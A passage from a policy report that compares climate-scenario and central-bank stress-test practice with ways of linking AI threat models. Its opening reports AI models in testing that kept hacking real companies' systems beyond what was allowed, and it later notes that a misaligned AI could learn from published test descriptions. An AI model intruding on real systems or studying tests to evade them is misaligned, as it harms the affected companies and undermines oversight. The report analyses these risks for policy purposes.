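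National authorities viewed the events differently. Rep. Casar, in his letter to Anthropic, treated them as a matter of oversight. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested models, and its own hacking challenge had led to similar intrusions. For the companies whose systems the models entered, the events were intrusions regardless of how the models had interpreted their surroundings.

Researchers who study global catastrophe have reason to care more about the cause of the accident than the damage. A model that goes on hacking skilfully after the evidence shows that its target is real looks much like a case of goal misgeneralisation, one half of the DeepMind researchers' path to catastrophe. On a milder reading, the models mostly believed what the testers had told them, and the main failure was human. The remedy depends on which reading is right, because better network settings would prevent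 a repeat of the accident but would not make a reckless model careful.

To decide between them, researchers need to know how often models behave this way when they have the chance. The published figures are hard to compare. Anthropic's initial review found three incidents, or about one in 47,000 test runs, while the British challenge found ten, or about one in 12. But the British testers had deliberately given one model internet access, and many of Anthropic's runs may have had none. If only 300 of Anthropic's runs were connected, the rate among those would be one in 100. The figure researchers most need from Anthropic is therefore the number of connected runs, and disclosing it would not help an attacker.

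Officials needed to know whether other labs had made the same configuration error. The labs also needed that information from one another, since events at OpenAI had prompted Anthropic's search. Anthropic's June proposal includes a channel through which developers would tell the government and one another about attempts to copy their models. The same channel could carry warnings about faulty test set-ups, so that when one lab found a fault, the others could start checking their own set-ups within days.

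## How climate research links global, national and local scenarios

No international body gives AI companies and governments a common set of scenarios to build on. Climate researchers have had one since 2014, when they published the basic narratives of the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), which describe five ways society could develop this century. Others have since adapted the SSPs to continents, countries, cities and industries. *Emerging regional perspectives of global climate change scenarios* (Pedde, Kok and colleagues, 2025) mentions a database of more than 1,370 such extensions. There are enough of them to show what tends to happen when people apply one set of global assumptions at lower levels.

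### Five pathways and a separate set of warming levels

The SSPs describe future societies that differ in how hard it would be to cut greenhouse gas emissions and how hard it would be to adapt to a warmer climate. *New European socio-economic scenarios for climate change research* (Kok, Pedde and colleagues, 2018) describes these as the two axes of the framework. Four pathways cover the combinations of high and low difficulty, and the fifth is in the middle on both axes.

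| Pathway | Theme | Cutting emissions | Adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1 | Sustainability | Easier | Easier |
| SSP2 | Middle of the road | Moderate | Moderate |
| SSP3 | Regional rivalry | Harder | Harder |
| SSP4 | Inequality | Easier | Harder |
| SSP5 | Fossil-fuelled development | Harder | Easier |

Researchers turned each narrative, such as "regional rivalry", into projections of population, income and urbanisation, because a computer model of crop prices needs numerical inputs. A public database gives population and income figures for individual countries.

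Other teams worked in parallel on the Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs), which describe how greenhouse gases could build up in the atmosphere. The number in each name is the extra energy the planet would absorb in 2100, in watts per square metre, so RCP8.5 leads to far more warming than RCP2.6. An RCP does not specify what kind of society produced the gases.

Researchers can therefore arrange the two sets as a matrix, with societies in the rows and warming levels in the columns. SSP5-8.5, for instance, is the cell that combines the SSP5 society with the highest warming level. The UK Climate Resilience Programme's *UK SSPs Quantification of Scenarios User Manual* (2021) allows any combination, although some are hard to justify. For example, a society committed to sustainability is unlikely to emit enough to reach the highest warming level.

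The matrix lets a planner separate the effect of the climate from the effect of society. In this invented example, a city estimates how many residents floods will affect in a typical year:

| | 2°C of warming | 4°C of warming |
|---|---|---|
| Strict planning rules, good defences | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Homes on the flood plain, poor defences | 4,000 | 6,000 |

The extra warming raises the number by half in either society, and poor planning quadruples it at either temperature. This comparison is useful to the city because it can change its planning rules but has little influence over global warming. Real studies sometimes reach similar conclusions. In one reviewed by Pedde and colleagues, the risk of violent conflict in sub-Saharan Africa was more closely associated with political rights and governance than with unusual temperatures.

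### Why climate policy comes in separately

*Advancing the development and use of climate-change scenarios* (Pedde, 2019) explains that the base narratives contain no explicit climate policy. If SSP5 already included a carbon tax, an analyst would have no untaxed version to compare it with when measuring the tax's effect. An analyst who didn't notice the tax might add another and count its effect twice.

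Researchers add policy through a further layer called shared policy assumptions. Pedersen, Gomes and colleagues (2025) write in *Science-policy* that these range from ambitious global cooperation to weak and fragmented efforts, and cover policies including carbon prices and land-use laws. An analyst picks a pathway, adds a set of policies and runs an integrated assessment model, which simulates the economy, energy and land use together. The model calculates the resulting emissions, and the analyst can see which warming level they lead to.

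Earlier scenarios left out climate policy partly for political reasons. According to Pedersen and colleagues, the American and Russian delegations succeeded in excluding it from the scenario assumptions after the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. Pedersen and colleagues think this weakened the scenarios' scientific credibility. The current framework adds policy back as a separate layer, so analysts can study a pathway with or without it.

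Modellers leave out the damage from climate change for a similar reason. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, asked the teams behind the newest emissions scenarios to omit any harm to farming, economic growth or ecosystems, because other researchers will estimate that harm later and would otherwise count it twice. The omission matters most in the hottest scenarios, which assume that the economy keeps burning fuel unharmed by the heat.

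Some AI scenarios don't make this separation. The mildest of the UK government's five scenarios includes legal and safety constraints, so a department would also need a version of the same future without them to work out how much they reduce the risk.

### From the world to Europe to the UK

The UK government must by law publish an assessment of climate risks every five years. It had paid for detailed climate projections but had no UK version of the SSPs to go with them. Researchers made one by adapting the global set, using a European set as an intermediate step.

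Kok and colleagues wanted European scenarios so close to the global ones that results could pass directly between the two, which is the tightest degree of linkage. In January 2015, 22 people from their own research project met for two days. Kok and colleagues had decided against a workshop with a broad range of participants because such a group might have arrived at futures that differed from the global scenarios.

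The group already had four European scenarios from an earlier project, written with outside participants. For each part of the century, the researchers checked whether the old text was close enough to the global pathway. If it was, they kept or adapted it. Otherwise, they extended the global text. Three of the old scenarios matched well enough to use. The fourth, Should I Stay or Should I Go, did not assume the heavy use of fossil fuels that defines SSP5, so they set it aside and wrote a new European version of SSP5.

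Whenever the two sets conflicted, the global one took precedence. The researchers also took population and economic output from the global database. They left out SSP2, partly because people offered an odd number of scenarios may treat the middle one as the best estimate.

Kok and colleagues acknowledge that the new scenarios had less detail than the old European ones and may have missed uncertainties specific to Europe. Any fault in the global scenarios could also carry over into the European ones. They call their matching "rather subjective" because there is no agreed rule for deciding when two scenarios are similar enough.

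The British researchers gave local people more say. Pedde, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *Enriching the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways*, describe a workshop of a day and a half with 21 participants from government, business, charities and research. It had four main sessions:

1. Before seeing the SSPs, participants listed the social and economic drivers they considered most important and uncertain for the UK. They gave each group of drivers two extremes, such as a nationalist country and a globally integrated one.
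2. The researchers presented the global and European narratives, with figures for UK population and economic output under each pathway. Participants then decided which extreme belonged in which pathway.
3. Five groups each wrote a British narrative for one pathway, with events on a timeline, and visited the other groups to compare drafts.
4. Each group drew trends to 2100 for variables such as farmland, fertiliser use and protected nature areas.

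The global level therefore set the outline of each pathway and the figures for population and output. Participants could choose the drivers, invent the events and decide how farming or nature would change. The order of the sessions mattered because people who had seen the global narratives first might have listed only the drivers in them.

In a second round in May 2020, 37 participants met online for four days. Harmáčková, Pedde and colleagues (2022), in *Improving regional applicability of the UK shared socioeconomic Pathways through iterative participatory co-design*, report that the new group could revise the first group's work. For technology, the first version contrasted benefit and damage to society, while the second contrasted slow and rapid development. The finished narratives contain much that the global set lacks. In the British SSP1, for instance, a UK-wide green alliance delivers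 the necessary policies and technologies, and the country has a fully circular economy by 2100, according to the UK Climate Resilience Programme's *UK-SSP1 Scenario Fact Sheet* (2021).

After the workshop, the researchers compared the British narratives with the global and European ones, and compared the British trends with the global database where it had figures. When they found gaps or inconsistencies, they followed up with participants through a survey and seven interviews of about an hour each. This is slower than always giving one level precedence, but it can show whether a mismatch is a mistake or reflects a real feature of the country.

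The process also has weaknesses. A few dozen volunteers cannot represent a whole country, and the people who wrote the scenarios also checked them. Participants rated the first workshop very highly, which is good evidence that they felt involved but not that their scenarios are plausible.

Researchers in the German city of Flensburg went further and gave local views priority over the global narratives. Residents and officials wanted "as little change as possible", so they rejected the unequal world of SSP4 and chose something more like SSP2. Their choice made the scenarios more familiar, but their dislike of SSP4 was not evidence that it was less likely.

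| Scenario set | Who wrote it | What happened when levels conflicted |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 22 researchers | The global version won |
| UK | 21 participants, then 37, with researchers | Researchers compared the versions and consulted participants again |
| Flensburg | Local participants, with researchers | The local view won |

### What 155 regional studies did

These three cases involve more local participation than most. Pedde and colleagues reviewed 155 studies published between 2014 and 2021 that extended the SSP narratives to particular regions, and sorted them into five approaches.

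| Approach | Studies | Share | Typical method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impacts first | 103 | About two-thirds | Models calculate effects such as changes in land use, mostly from global assumptions |
| Multiscale first | 28 | 18% | Participants combine local developments with the global narratives |
| Adaptation first | 9 | 6% | Local people consider how their area could adapt |
| Local and narrative quantifications | 7 | 5% | Researchers turn local knowledge into figures, usually for one sector |
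| Framing | 5 | 3% | Researchers work down from the global narratives in words and refine the concepts |

The published counts add up to 152 rather than 155, but this does not change the pattern. Top-down quantitative studies dominate, even though the reviewers designed their search to find narratives and local participation. Of the 81 purely top-down studies in the largest group, only seven involved any participation, and some of those defined it loosely. A study of Crete, for example, consulted the regional water authority.

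This pattern probably arises because anyone can download a country's population figures in minutes, whereas a workshop takes months to organise and its results are harder to feed into a model. The reviewers also point to the influence of funders and of the large global modelling teams.

None of the 155 studies had a first author affiliated with an African institution, although some covered African countries. Overall, 68% had authors based in the country they studied, compared with 81% for studies of richer countries. A researcher in Europe can run a sound model of Ghana's coast but may not know which global assumptions would seem absurd to people who live there.

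Local participants sometimes reject a global assumption. In Hungary, they doubted that SSP5, with its rapid growth driven by fossil fuels, was credible for their country, and their version departed from it. The researchers would not have heard this objection if they had simply scaled down the global figures. Pedde found in her thesis that SSP5 tended to be the pathway whose local versions diverged most from the global one.

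Places can also develop very differently without contradicting the global pathway. McManamay and colleagues (2024), whom Pedde and colleagues quote, ran regional simulations and concluded that "trajectories can vary dramatically among local scales" under the same global conditions. A local planner therefore cannot simply apply the regional growth rate, since economic growth of 3% across a region can include rates of 2% and 12% within it.

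National officials seem to find emissions scenarios less useful for their own policies than for negotiations. Pedersen and colleagues surveyed the officials who coordinate climate policy with the UN. Respondents rated the scenarios' relevance to international treaties at 4.2 on a five-point scale, and their relevance to national policy lower. In high-income countries, 16 of 19 respondents knew the scenarios well enough to say what they described, compared with 16 of 25 in other countries. Only 57 of 278 officials answered, and they were probably more interested in scenarios than those who didn't.

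### Checking scenarios against the record

Researchers need a way to screen out scenarios that start from false premises. The Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium, whose members build the models behind most emissions scenarios, has published numerical criteria for this. Its 2026 criteria include one set of tests for whether a scenario matches the past and two for whether its future looks feasible and sustainable.

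| Quantity | Limit | If a scenario breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| CO₂ from energy and industry | Within 20% of the historical figure | Fails vetting |
| Area of cropland | Within 20% of the historical figure up to 2020, and 30% in 2025 | Fails vetting |
| Nuclear capacity in 2030 | At most 10% above the highest official estimate of 461 gigawatts | High concern about feasibility |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air in 2050 | At most 4.9 billion tonnes a year | Medium concern about feasibility |
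| Food available per person | At least 2,220 kilocalories a day | High concern about sustainability |
| CO₂ stored underground, 2020–2100 | At most 1,460 billion tonnes | High concern about sustainability |

If the world emitted 40 billion tonnes of CO₂ from energy and industry in a given year, a scenario's figure for that year could be anywhere from 32 to 48 billion. The range allows for errors in both the historical data and the model. A scenario that starts too low would make reaching zero emissions look easier than it is.

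Some limits are looser for regions than for the world. A scenario raises a medium concern if global nuclear capacity in 2030 is more than 15% below today's, but a single region's capacity can fall by up to 52% before it raises the same concern. This makes sense because one region can close its reactors while another builds more, and the changes partly cancel out in the global total.

The consortium has had to adjust its tests. Covid-19 made 2020 an unusual year, so a scenario can pass by matching either the 2020 figure or the average for 2018 to 2022, whichever is more lenient. The solar capacity reported for several models was also far too low for the electricity produced, so the consortium added an exception to avoid flagging them unfairly.

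These tests are good for catching a wrong starting point. They are much less useful for judging whether a scenario is plausible in 2100, because a model that reproduces the past accurately can still rest on unlikely assumptions about the future. Climate researchers argued for years about how to judge that plausibility.

### The dispute over the highest-emission scenario

RCP8.5 dates from 2011, and SSP5-8.5 later replaced it as the highest scenario in general use. Both assumed a large expansion in coal use. Scientists used them to study severe warming, but critics objected that such high emissions were implausible and that readers could mistake an extreme case for the expected one.

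In April 2026, Van Vuuren and colleagues agreed that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible". They cited the falling cost of renewable energy, the spread of climate policy and recent emissions. Their new set has seven scenarios, named after their emissions paths. The highest, called High, assumes governments roll back their climate policies. It is based on SSP3, which describes regional rivalry, instead of SSP5, because the two led to similar emissions and a divided world would find it harder to adapt.

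Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model:

| | SSP5-8.5 | New High scenario | New Medium scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| CO₂ emissions in 2100, billion tonnes | 126 | 55 | 34 |
| Total CO₂ emissions from 2024 to 2100, billion tonnes | About 7,600 | 3,820 | 2,814 |
| Warming by 2100, central estimate | 4.7°C | 3.3°C | 2.9°C |

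The Medium scenario assumes that governments keep the policies they had in 2025. Every scenario in the new set includes some climate policy, so researchers now compare stronger or weaker policies with current ones. The low end of the range has also changed because emissions have not fallen as the most optimistic older scenarios assumed. Even the Very Low scenario temporarily exceeds 1.5°C of warming.

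The decision to retire the old scenario quickly became political. US President Donald Trump posted that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, *On the death of RCP8.5*). *Factcheck* (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026) calls his claims false. Researchers outside the IPCC develop and coordinate the scenarios, which the IPCC then uses in its reports. The old scenario was also never a forecast.

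Critics of how people used SSP5-8.5 still have a point. Hausfather estimates that real progress accounts for about 0.7°C of the roughly 1.7°C gap between that scenario and the current path. The remaining 1°C reflects that the scenario was never particularly likely. A town that treated it as the normal outlook would have overestimated its most likely flood risk from the start. It was more reasonable to use the scenario to test whether the town's defences could survive an extreme case.

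Roger Pielke Jr., a long-standing critic of the old scenarios, welcomed their retirement but doubts that the matter is settled. Pielke (2026), in *The Retreat Continues*, describes SSP3-7.0, the next highest of the old scenarios, as officially implausible too, although the new design uses that word only for emissions at the level of SSP5-8.5. Pielke (2026), in *Is the New HIGH Climate Scenario Plausible?*, also questions the replacement, recalling a 1995 argument by Jesse Ausubel that the carbon produced per unit of energy had been falling since 1900, long before governments had climate policies.

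The designers concede that plausibility is a subjective judgement, and they attach no probabilities to their scenarios. In the High scenario, the world burns considerably more fossil fuel than its known reserves, but less than estimates of all the fuel in the ground. Known reserves are the deposits that companies can extract at current prices with current technology, so the scenario's plausibility depends partly on future prices and technology, which reasonable people can disagree about.

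Lower emissions do not rule out extreme warming, because scientists are unsure how strongly the climate will respond. The World Climate Research Programme's *cmip7 scenarios explainer* notes that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100. Hausfather puts the chance at about 3% even in the Medium scenario. A town that tested its flood defences against 4°C of warming can keep doing so, but it should change its explanation of how the world would get that warm, and probably how much it is willing to spend on preparing for it.

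### How long a revision takes

Climate modelling groups renew their scenarios every six to seven years. Planning for the latest set began at a meeting in Reading in June 2023. About 80 advisers received a draft later that year, and an open review followed in May 2024. Modelling teams began work that September, and the final emissions data came out on 1 September 2026. The IPCC report that will use these scenarios is expected in 2028 or 2029, according to Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios*.

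Modellers began producing data for the previous round of scenarios in 2015, and by the time the last climate simulations finished in 2020, some of the projected years had already passed. The new scenarios match actual emissions up to 2023 and stay close to recent trends until 2025.

National and local versions lag further behind. Researchers updated the population and economic figures behind the SSPs in 2024, which raised the world population in SSP2 for 2100 by a billion, to 9.9 billion. Both versions of the British narratives predate that update, so an analyst who combined them with the new global figures would be mixing different population and economic assumptions under the same scenario name. A version number on each set would at least make the mismatch visible.

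### AI as a missing driver

The SSPs may need a more basic revision because of AI. In a 2024 commentary, Carlsen and colleagues argued that researchers should take better account of emerging technologies in the pathways. According to a summary by the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI), they reason that AI could affect every driver in the SSPs and is changing so fast that it could soon make the current scenarios obsolete.

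An economy that grows by 2% a year from 2026 is 4.3 times as large by 2100. If AI raised growth to 4%, the economy would be 18 times as large, and energy use, incomes and the money available for flood defences would all be very different. AI could also widen inequality or intensify rivalry between countries, which might move a society from one pathway towards another.

The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) may not suit an AI planner who needs a global scenario. They already cover population, growth and international cooperation, but their economic projections may rest on assumptions about technology that contradict the planner's own. For example, a threat model in which AI automates most research by 2030 would fit poorly with a world economy that grows much as it did before.

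### How far the comparison with AI goes

Climate researchers can revise their scenarios slowly because the climate and the energy system change slowly. Van Vuuren and colleagues expect emissions in their seven scenarios to stay fairly close together until 2030. Forecasts of AI can change greatly within months, so a shared set of AI scenarios revised every seven years would be out of date long before anyone had written the national versions.

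The main drivers of climate scenarios are also easier to measure than those of AI scenarios. Governments count people and record fuel use, so the consortium can reject a scenario that misses the historical figure by more than 20%. AI has no equivalent record, because labs use their own measures of capability, which outsiders often cannot check. A similar test for AI scenarios could start with quantities that outsiders can estimate, such as computing power, but these would cover only part of what a threat model needs.

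Physics lets climate researchers link scenarios at different levels. A tonne of CO₂ warms the planet by about the same amount whether it comes from Hungary or Japan, so researchers can add up national emissions and calculate a range for global warming. The range is wide, from 2.6°C to 4.4°C for the High scenario, but scientists broadly agree on how to calculate it. No comparable formula converts the capabilities of ten AI models into a number of deaths, because the harm also depends on who uses the models and where.

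Climate scenarios have political opponents, as the dispute over RCP8.5 showed, but publishing a scenario does not change how the atmosphere behaves. Climate researchers can therefore put nearly all their assumptions in a public database and invite anyone to check them. Publishing AI threat scenarios is riskier, because an attacker might change tactics in response and a misaligned AI system might learn from a description of the tests meant to catch it. Developers of a shared set of AI scenarios would have to keep some of the attack scenarios confidential, so fewer people could review them.

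## How central banks pass climate scenarios down to individual banks

Climate change can cost a bank money, for example when a flood ruins a borrower's factory or a carbon tax bankrupts a coal company. To estimate its losses, a bank needs assumptions about global warming and government policy that it cannot easily work out alone. Central banks therefore adapt a common set of global scenarios to their own countries, ask individual banks to estimate their losses, and combine the results. This process links the same company, national and global levels as AI threat models do, with a financial supervisor (the authority that checks whether banks and insurers are sound) at the national level.

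### From a global scenario to a loan book

The scenarios come from the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a voluntary group founded in 2017 that had 147 central banks and supervisors as members in December 2025. NGFS's *Guide to climate scenario analysis for central banks and supervisors* (2025) describes a set of long-term scenarios that run to 2100. They all assume the same social and economic trends, known as SSP2, and differ mainly in climate policy. In Net Zero 2050, governments act immediately. In Delayed Transition, they wait until 2030 and then act abruptly, and in Current Policies, they add no new policies.

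The scenarios reach individual banks in four steps:

1. NGFS publishes figures for carbon prices, energy use, temperature and economic output in each scenario.
2. A national supervisor chooses a few scenarios and adapts them to its country.
3. Each bank estimates what it would lose on its own loans.
4. The supervisor checks the estimates, combines them and looks for dangers to the whole financial system.

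A supervisor can also do the third step itself, using data that banks already report. This is quicker and makes the results more consistent, but banks usually know more about their borrowers.

National supervisors sometimes change the global scenarios considerably. In Japan's first exercise, banks projected modest losses, possibly because the scenarios let companies pass carbon costs on to customers quickly and fully. For the second exercise, in 2025, the Bank of Japan and the Financial Services Agency assumed that companies would need three years to adjust, and reduced the share of costs that companies could pass on.

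The Bank of Mexico wrote its own scenario, in which the world pursues net-zero emissions and Mexico does not. The model used the global emissions path as a boundary condition and calculated what Mexico would do within it. In preliminary results, Mexico's greenhouse gas emissions were even higher than under the Current Policies scenario, mainly because cattle and dairy farming expanded in Mexico while other countries taxed methane.

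### The Bank of England's 2021 exercise

The Bank of England, the UK's central bank, ran one of the most detailed exercises of this kind. According to its *Results of the 2021 Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES)* (2022), seven banks took part, including Barclays and HSBC, along with eleven insurers, counting the Lloyd's insurance market as one. The banks accounted for about 70% of bank lending to British households and businesses.

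Each of the three scenarios started from an NGFS one and covered 30 years:

| | Early Action | Late Action | No Additional Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGFS starting point | Net Zero 2050 | Delayed Transition | Current Policies |
| Climate policy | Tightens gradually from the start | Starts ten years late, then tightens suddenly | No new policy |
| Carbon price in 2050, per tonne | Just under $900 | Over $1,000 | No rise from about $30 |
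| Warming by 2050 | 1.8°C | 1.8°C | 3.3°C |
| Banks' extra credit losses | About £85 billion | About £110 billion | Loss rates just over 50% above normal |
| Fall in value of insurers' investments | 8% | 11% | 15% |

The Bank of England added details that the global set lacked, such as output for 59 British industries and a rule that every home must meet a minimum energy rating from 2035. In the third scenario, it also made severe weather arrive earlier. Scientists would expect 3.3°C of warming only later in the century, but the Bank deliberately placed its effects within 30 years to test what firms could withstand.

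Firms had to assume they would keep the loans and investments they held at the end of 2020. A bank that had lent to a coal mine would still have that loan in 2050, which is unrealistic and probably made the projected losses too high. But the assumption made the results easier to interpret, because firms could not reduce their losses by promising to sell risky assets in time.

In Late Action, about 40% of the banks' extra losses came in the first five years after policy tightened. Across the scenarios, climate losses reduced firms' yearly profits by an average of 10–15%. The Bank of England thought firms could bear this in the two scenarios with new climate policy. The figures for No Additional Action are the least reliable. The Bank's staff estimated that filling gaps in the banks' models could raise losses on corporate loans in that scenario by 40%, which would bring its total losses to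 about the Late Action level. They also thought the rise in British insurance losses could be up to four times as large as insurers had projected.

Banks disagreed widely even when they assessed the same borrower in the same scenario. About a fifth of their largest corporate loans were to companies that also borrowed from another participating bank. For these companies, the highest estimated loss rate was on average about ten times the lowest.

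Some of the gap reflected differences between the loans. Banks also disagreed about whether borrowers would carry out their plans to cut emissions, and many relied on outside companies' models that they could only partly check. The Bank of England had let banks choose their own methods so that they would develop their skills. The spread is good evidence that a shared scenario does not make banks' estimates agree, but stricter instructions might have narrowed it.

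For total corporate lending, the highest loss rate was only about twice the lowest, perhaps because high and low estimates for individual companies partly cancelled out. A supervisor who saw only the totals would have underestimated the disagreement.

### What only the supervisor could see

Most banks planned to lend less to oil and gas producers, petroleum manufacturers and mining companies. This can be sensible for one bank, since the borrower may find another lender, but it is much riskier if every bank does it at once. Suppose a refinery owes five banks £100 million each, and each bank plans to withdraw £60 million. Each might expect the other four to replace its money, but together they would withdraw £300 million. The refinery could then go bankrupt and fail to repay the rest.

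The Bank of England worried that such cuts could reduce the supply of fossil fuels before renewable energy was ready to replace them. In February 2022 it started a second round of questions, in which firms had to assume that their competitors were acting similarly. Banks then recognised that withdrawing credit from smaller borrowers might make those borrowers insolvent. They also expected green investments to be less profitable if everyone wanted them. But few banks explained how they would change their plans.

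Firms planned broadly similar cuts in all three scenarios, even the one with no new climate policy, because they mostly relied on plans they had already published. The exercise showed that those plans could conflict, but it is a poor guide to what firms would do in a real crisis.

The supervisor could also compare banks with insurers, whose decisions affect banks' losses because a home that nobody will insure is hard to sell or remortgage. In the No Additional Action scenario, the insurers' answers implied that about 7% of the households they covered could lose their insurance. The banks, following the supervisor's guidance, had assumed that coverage would fall from 95% to 90% of households. The figures are fairly close, but if the insurers had underestimated flood damage, the banks' estimates of their mortgage losses would probably be too low as well.

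Supervisors can use the upward test for nesting here. The NGFS guide similarly recommends that they check whether firms' combined changes remain realistic within the scenario. In the British exercise, however, the economic scenario for No Additional Action left out the further damage that firms could do by reducing lending and insurance.

### Why NGFS added short-term scenarios

A bank usually plans three to five years ahead, so a scenario that runs to 2100 is of limited use in deciding how much money it needs to survive the next recession. Long-term scenarios also show smooth trends, but a sudden policy change or a series of disasters could cause heavy losses within a year.

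Some supervisors had already built shorter scenarios themselves. European authorities combined an NGFS scenario with assumptions from the EU's regular bank stress test to cover 2024 to 2030. In one version, investors suddenly abandon polluting industries in 2026.

On 7 May 2025 the NGFS released its own four short-term scenarios, which run to 2030 (NGFS, 2025). Carbon Tracker, a think tank that studies climate risk in finance, says the NGFS did so after feedback from users who wanted scenarios that matched their business and investment horizons. In Highway to Paris, governments cut emissions gradually, while in Sudden Wake-Up Call they start three years late and act abruptly. NGFS (2025) estimates that global output in 2030 would fall by 0.4% in the first scenario and 1.3% in the second. The other two scenarios include extreme weather in 2026 and 2027.

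The short-term models contain more financial detail, including the chance that companies in different industries default. They also let financial trouble affect the rest of the economy. When investors demand higher returns from an industry, its companies invest and produce less. The long-term models have no such feedback from the economy to the energy system.

Users cannot compare losses in the two sets directly, because the baselines differ. The long-term economic baseline is an imaginary world without climate change or climate policy, while the short-term one includes policies governments have pledged. Suppose output would be 100 in the imaginary world, 99 with pledged policies and 98 in a bad scenario. The loss in the bad scenario is then 2% against the long-term baseline but about 1% against the short-term one.

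### One damage estimate used by everyone

The NGFS uses three separate models to calculate how economies might cut emissions, so a fault in one may show up as a disagreement with the others. But its fifth set of long-term scenarios, published in November 2024, relied on a single formula for the economic damage from gradual warming. The formula came from a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Kotz and colleagues at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK).

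The paper used data from more than 1,600 regions over 40 years. PIK's *38 trillion dollars in damages each year* reports the paper's main result, that past emissions had already committed the world to a 19% loss of income by 2049, compared with a world without further climate change. The formula covered more kinds of weather than earlier ones and allowed damage to last for years. Dutch bank ABN AMRO's *New NGFS scenarios* reports that global damage in the new set of scenarios was two to four times as large as in the previous set.

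In August 2025 *Nature* published two critiques of the paper. According to NGFS (2025), the critics said that the results were sensitive to removing Uzbekistan, whose economic data contained inaccuracies, and that the paper may have understated its uncertainty by neglecting links between neighbouring regions. For example, regions that share a drought do not provide fully independent evidence about its effects. The researchers revised their analysis, but the journal decided that the changes were too large for a correction. PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) explains that the researchers retracted the paper on 3 December and planned to submit a new version.

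The retraction does not show that climate damage will be small. Before the retraction, NGFS had told users that the revision had a limited effect on the results, though other scientists had not yet reviewed the revision. The larger problem for supervisors is that banks using the same formula would share any error in it, so similar losses at ten banks would not confirm the estimate. The tenfold spread in the British exercise was inconvenient, but it showed that the estimates were uncertain.

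NGFS did not replace the formula immediately, but it warned users and listed the affected results, which included all its long-term economic projections with gradual climate damage. The short-term set was unaffected, as were projections covering only the effects of climate policy, except for one model run that also included climate damage. NGFS also set up an independent scientific advisory committee and promised a new method in its next long-term set, due at the end of 2026. That set was not yet on NGFS's list of publications in late October.

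Several major supervisors had used older scenarios, so their results did not depend on the retracted paper. *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios*, by the accounting and consulting firm Forvis Mazars, lists exercises in the UK, the euro area, Canada, Singapore, Hong Kong and Japan, all of which used the second, third or fourth set. The supervisors avoided the problem because of timing, not because anyone had found the error. NGFS left other users to decide how to treat the affected figures, and it is unclear how many banks recalculated their losses.

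Roger Pielke Jr., who also criticised the highest emissions scenarios, objected in *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism* that NGFS had not corrected the formula at once. But a quick replacement would have carried its own risk, because NGFS (2024) considered its previous formula more likely to underestimate losses. Pielke's objection to relying on one paper, in *Too Big to Fail*, is harder to answer. He cites a test of 800 plausible formulas, whose results ranged from large economic gains to large losses. If NGFS had published results from several formulas, users would have seen much of that uncertainty from the start.

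### What AI supervisors would need

Central banks and supervisors take part in NGFS voluntarily. The US Federal Reserve and several other American agencies left in early 2025, as ESG Dive reported, but other countries could still use its scenarios. A supervisor has much more power over its banks than NGFS has over its members. The Bank of England has legal duties to protect the financial system and the safety of individual firms. It required participants to submit loss projections, gave each firm feedback, and used the results in its continuing supervision.

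AI supervisors have only some of what made the climate exercises work:

| Requirement | Climate exercises | AI supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Shared scenarios | NGFS publishes them with detailed figures | The OECD and the UK government have published sets, but labs do not have to use them |
| Legal power over firms | Supervisors can require answers and follow them up | Partial: several laws require reports, and the EU's AI Office receives risk estimates from labs that follow its code |
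| Common records | Firms keep accounts of their loans and investments | None for capabilities, which labs measure in their own ways |
| Common unit | Money | Deaths, dollars or words, depending on the document |
| Independent checks | Supervisors' staff can test firms' estimates | Partial: government institutes test some models, and outside evaluators review some reports |

Common records may be the hardest of these to create. The Bank of England's *Guidance for participants of the 2021 Biennial Exploratory Scenario* (2021) included data templates, so banks reported their losses in the same form. But banks struggled to assign some large customers to an industry and often did not know where customers' factories were. Researchers also had to map the industry codes in banks' records to the energy categories in climate models. AI supervisors could start with imperfect records too, but they would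 first have to agree on what labs should record.

The Bank of England could safely hold global warming fixed while it studied each bank, because no single British bank can noticeably change the temperature in 2050. AI regulators probably won't be able to hold the pace of AI progress fixed while they study a leading lab, because the lab helps set that pace.

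## Ways to link AI threat models, with a worked example

No published system seems to link AI threat models at the company, national and global levels. People could build one in at least three ways. Countries and labs could adapt a common set of global scenarios, as central banks and the banks they supervise do for climate change. A regulator could combine labs' risk estimates into a model of the whole industry. Or an analyst could leave every threat model as it is and write a crosswalk showing how their parts correspond.

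An AI-assisted cyber attack on a country's hospitals is a good test of these designs because one lab's model could contribute to it, the national government would have to deal with it, and it could be part of a wave that hits many countries.

### Three versions of one attack

The lab, the country and all the figures in this example are invented. The lab plans to release a new model in January 2027 and publish its weights at the end of that year. The lab's staff consider whether a customer with little technical skill could use the model to disable hospitals and cause at least 2,000 deaths before the next risk report in July. They estimate that the release adds 0.002 percentage points, or 1 in 50,000, to the chance of this happening.

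The government's risk assessors assess a different attack, in which a criminal gang disables a third of the country's hospitals for a week and about 200 patients die. They put the chance at 4.7% over 2027 and 2028, assuming that gangs will keep using the tools they had in 2026.

The global version adapts "Decentralised mayhem", a storyline from CFG's *The future of AI*. In late 2027, a fictional company releases a capable open-weight model with safeguards designed to survive retraining. That December, a research collective removes the safeguards without making the model any worse. Copies spread online, and ransomware overwhelms retailers, logistics networks and local governments. The adaptation adds hospitals to these targets and does not give the scenario a probability.

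### A common set of global scenarios

If the health ministry and the lab both started from "Decentralised mayhem", they would plan for the same unguarded model in the same month. Their results would then be easy to compare, which is the main attraction of a common set.

CFG drew on the SSPs when it wrote its five futures. Like the climate researchers, it began by listing the drivers that could shape the future. It then cut the list from 25 to nine, each with a yes-or-no definition. "Automated AI R&D", for example, means that AI agents could speed up the whole research process at least threefold, even if nobody uses them that way.

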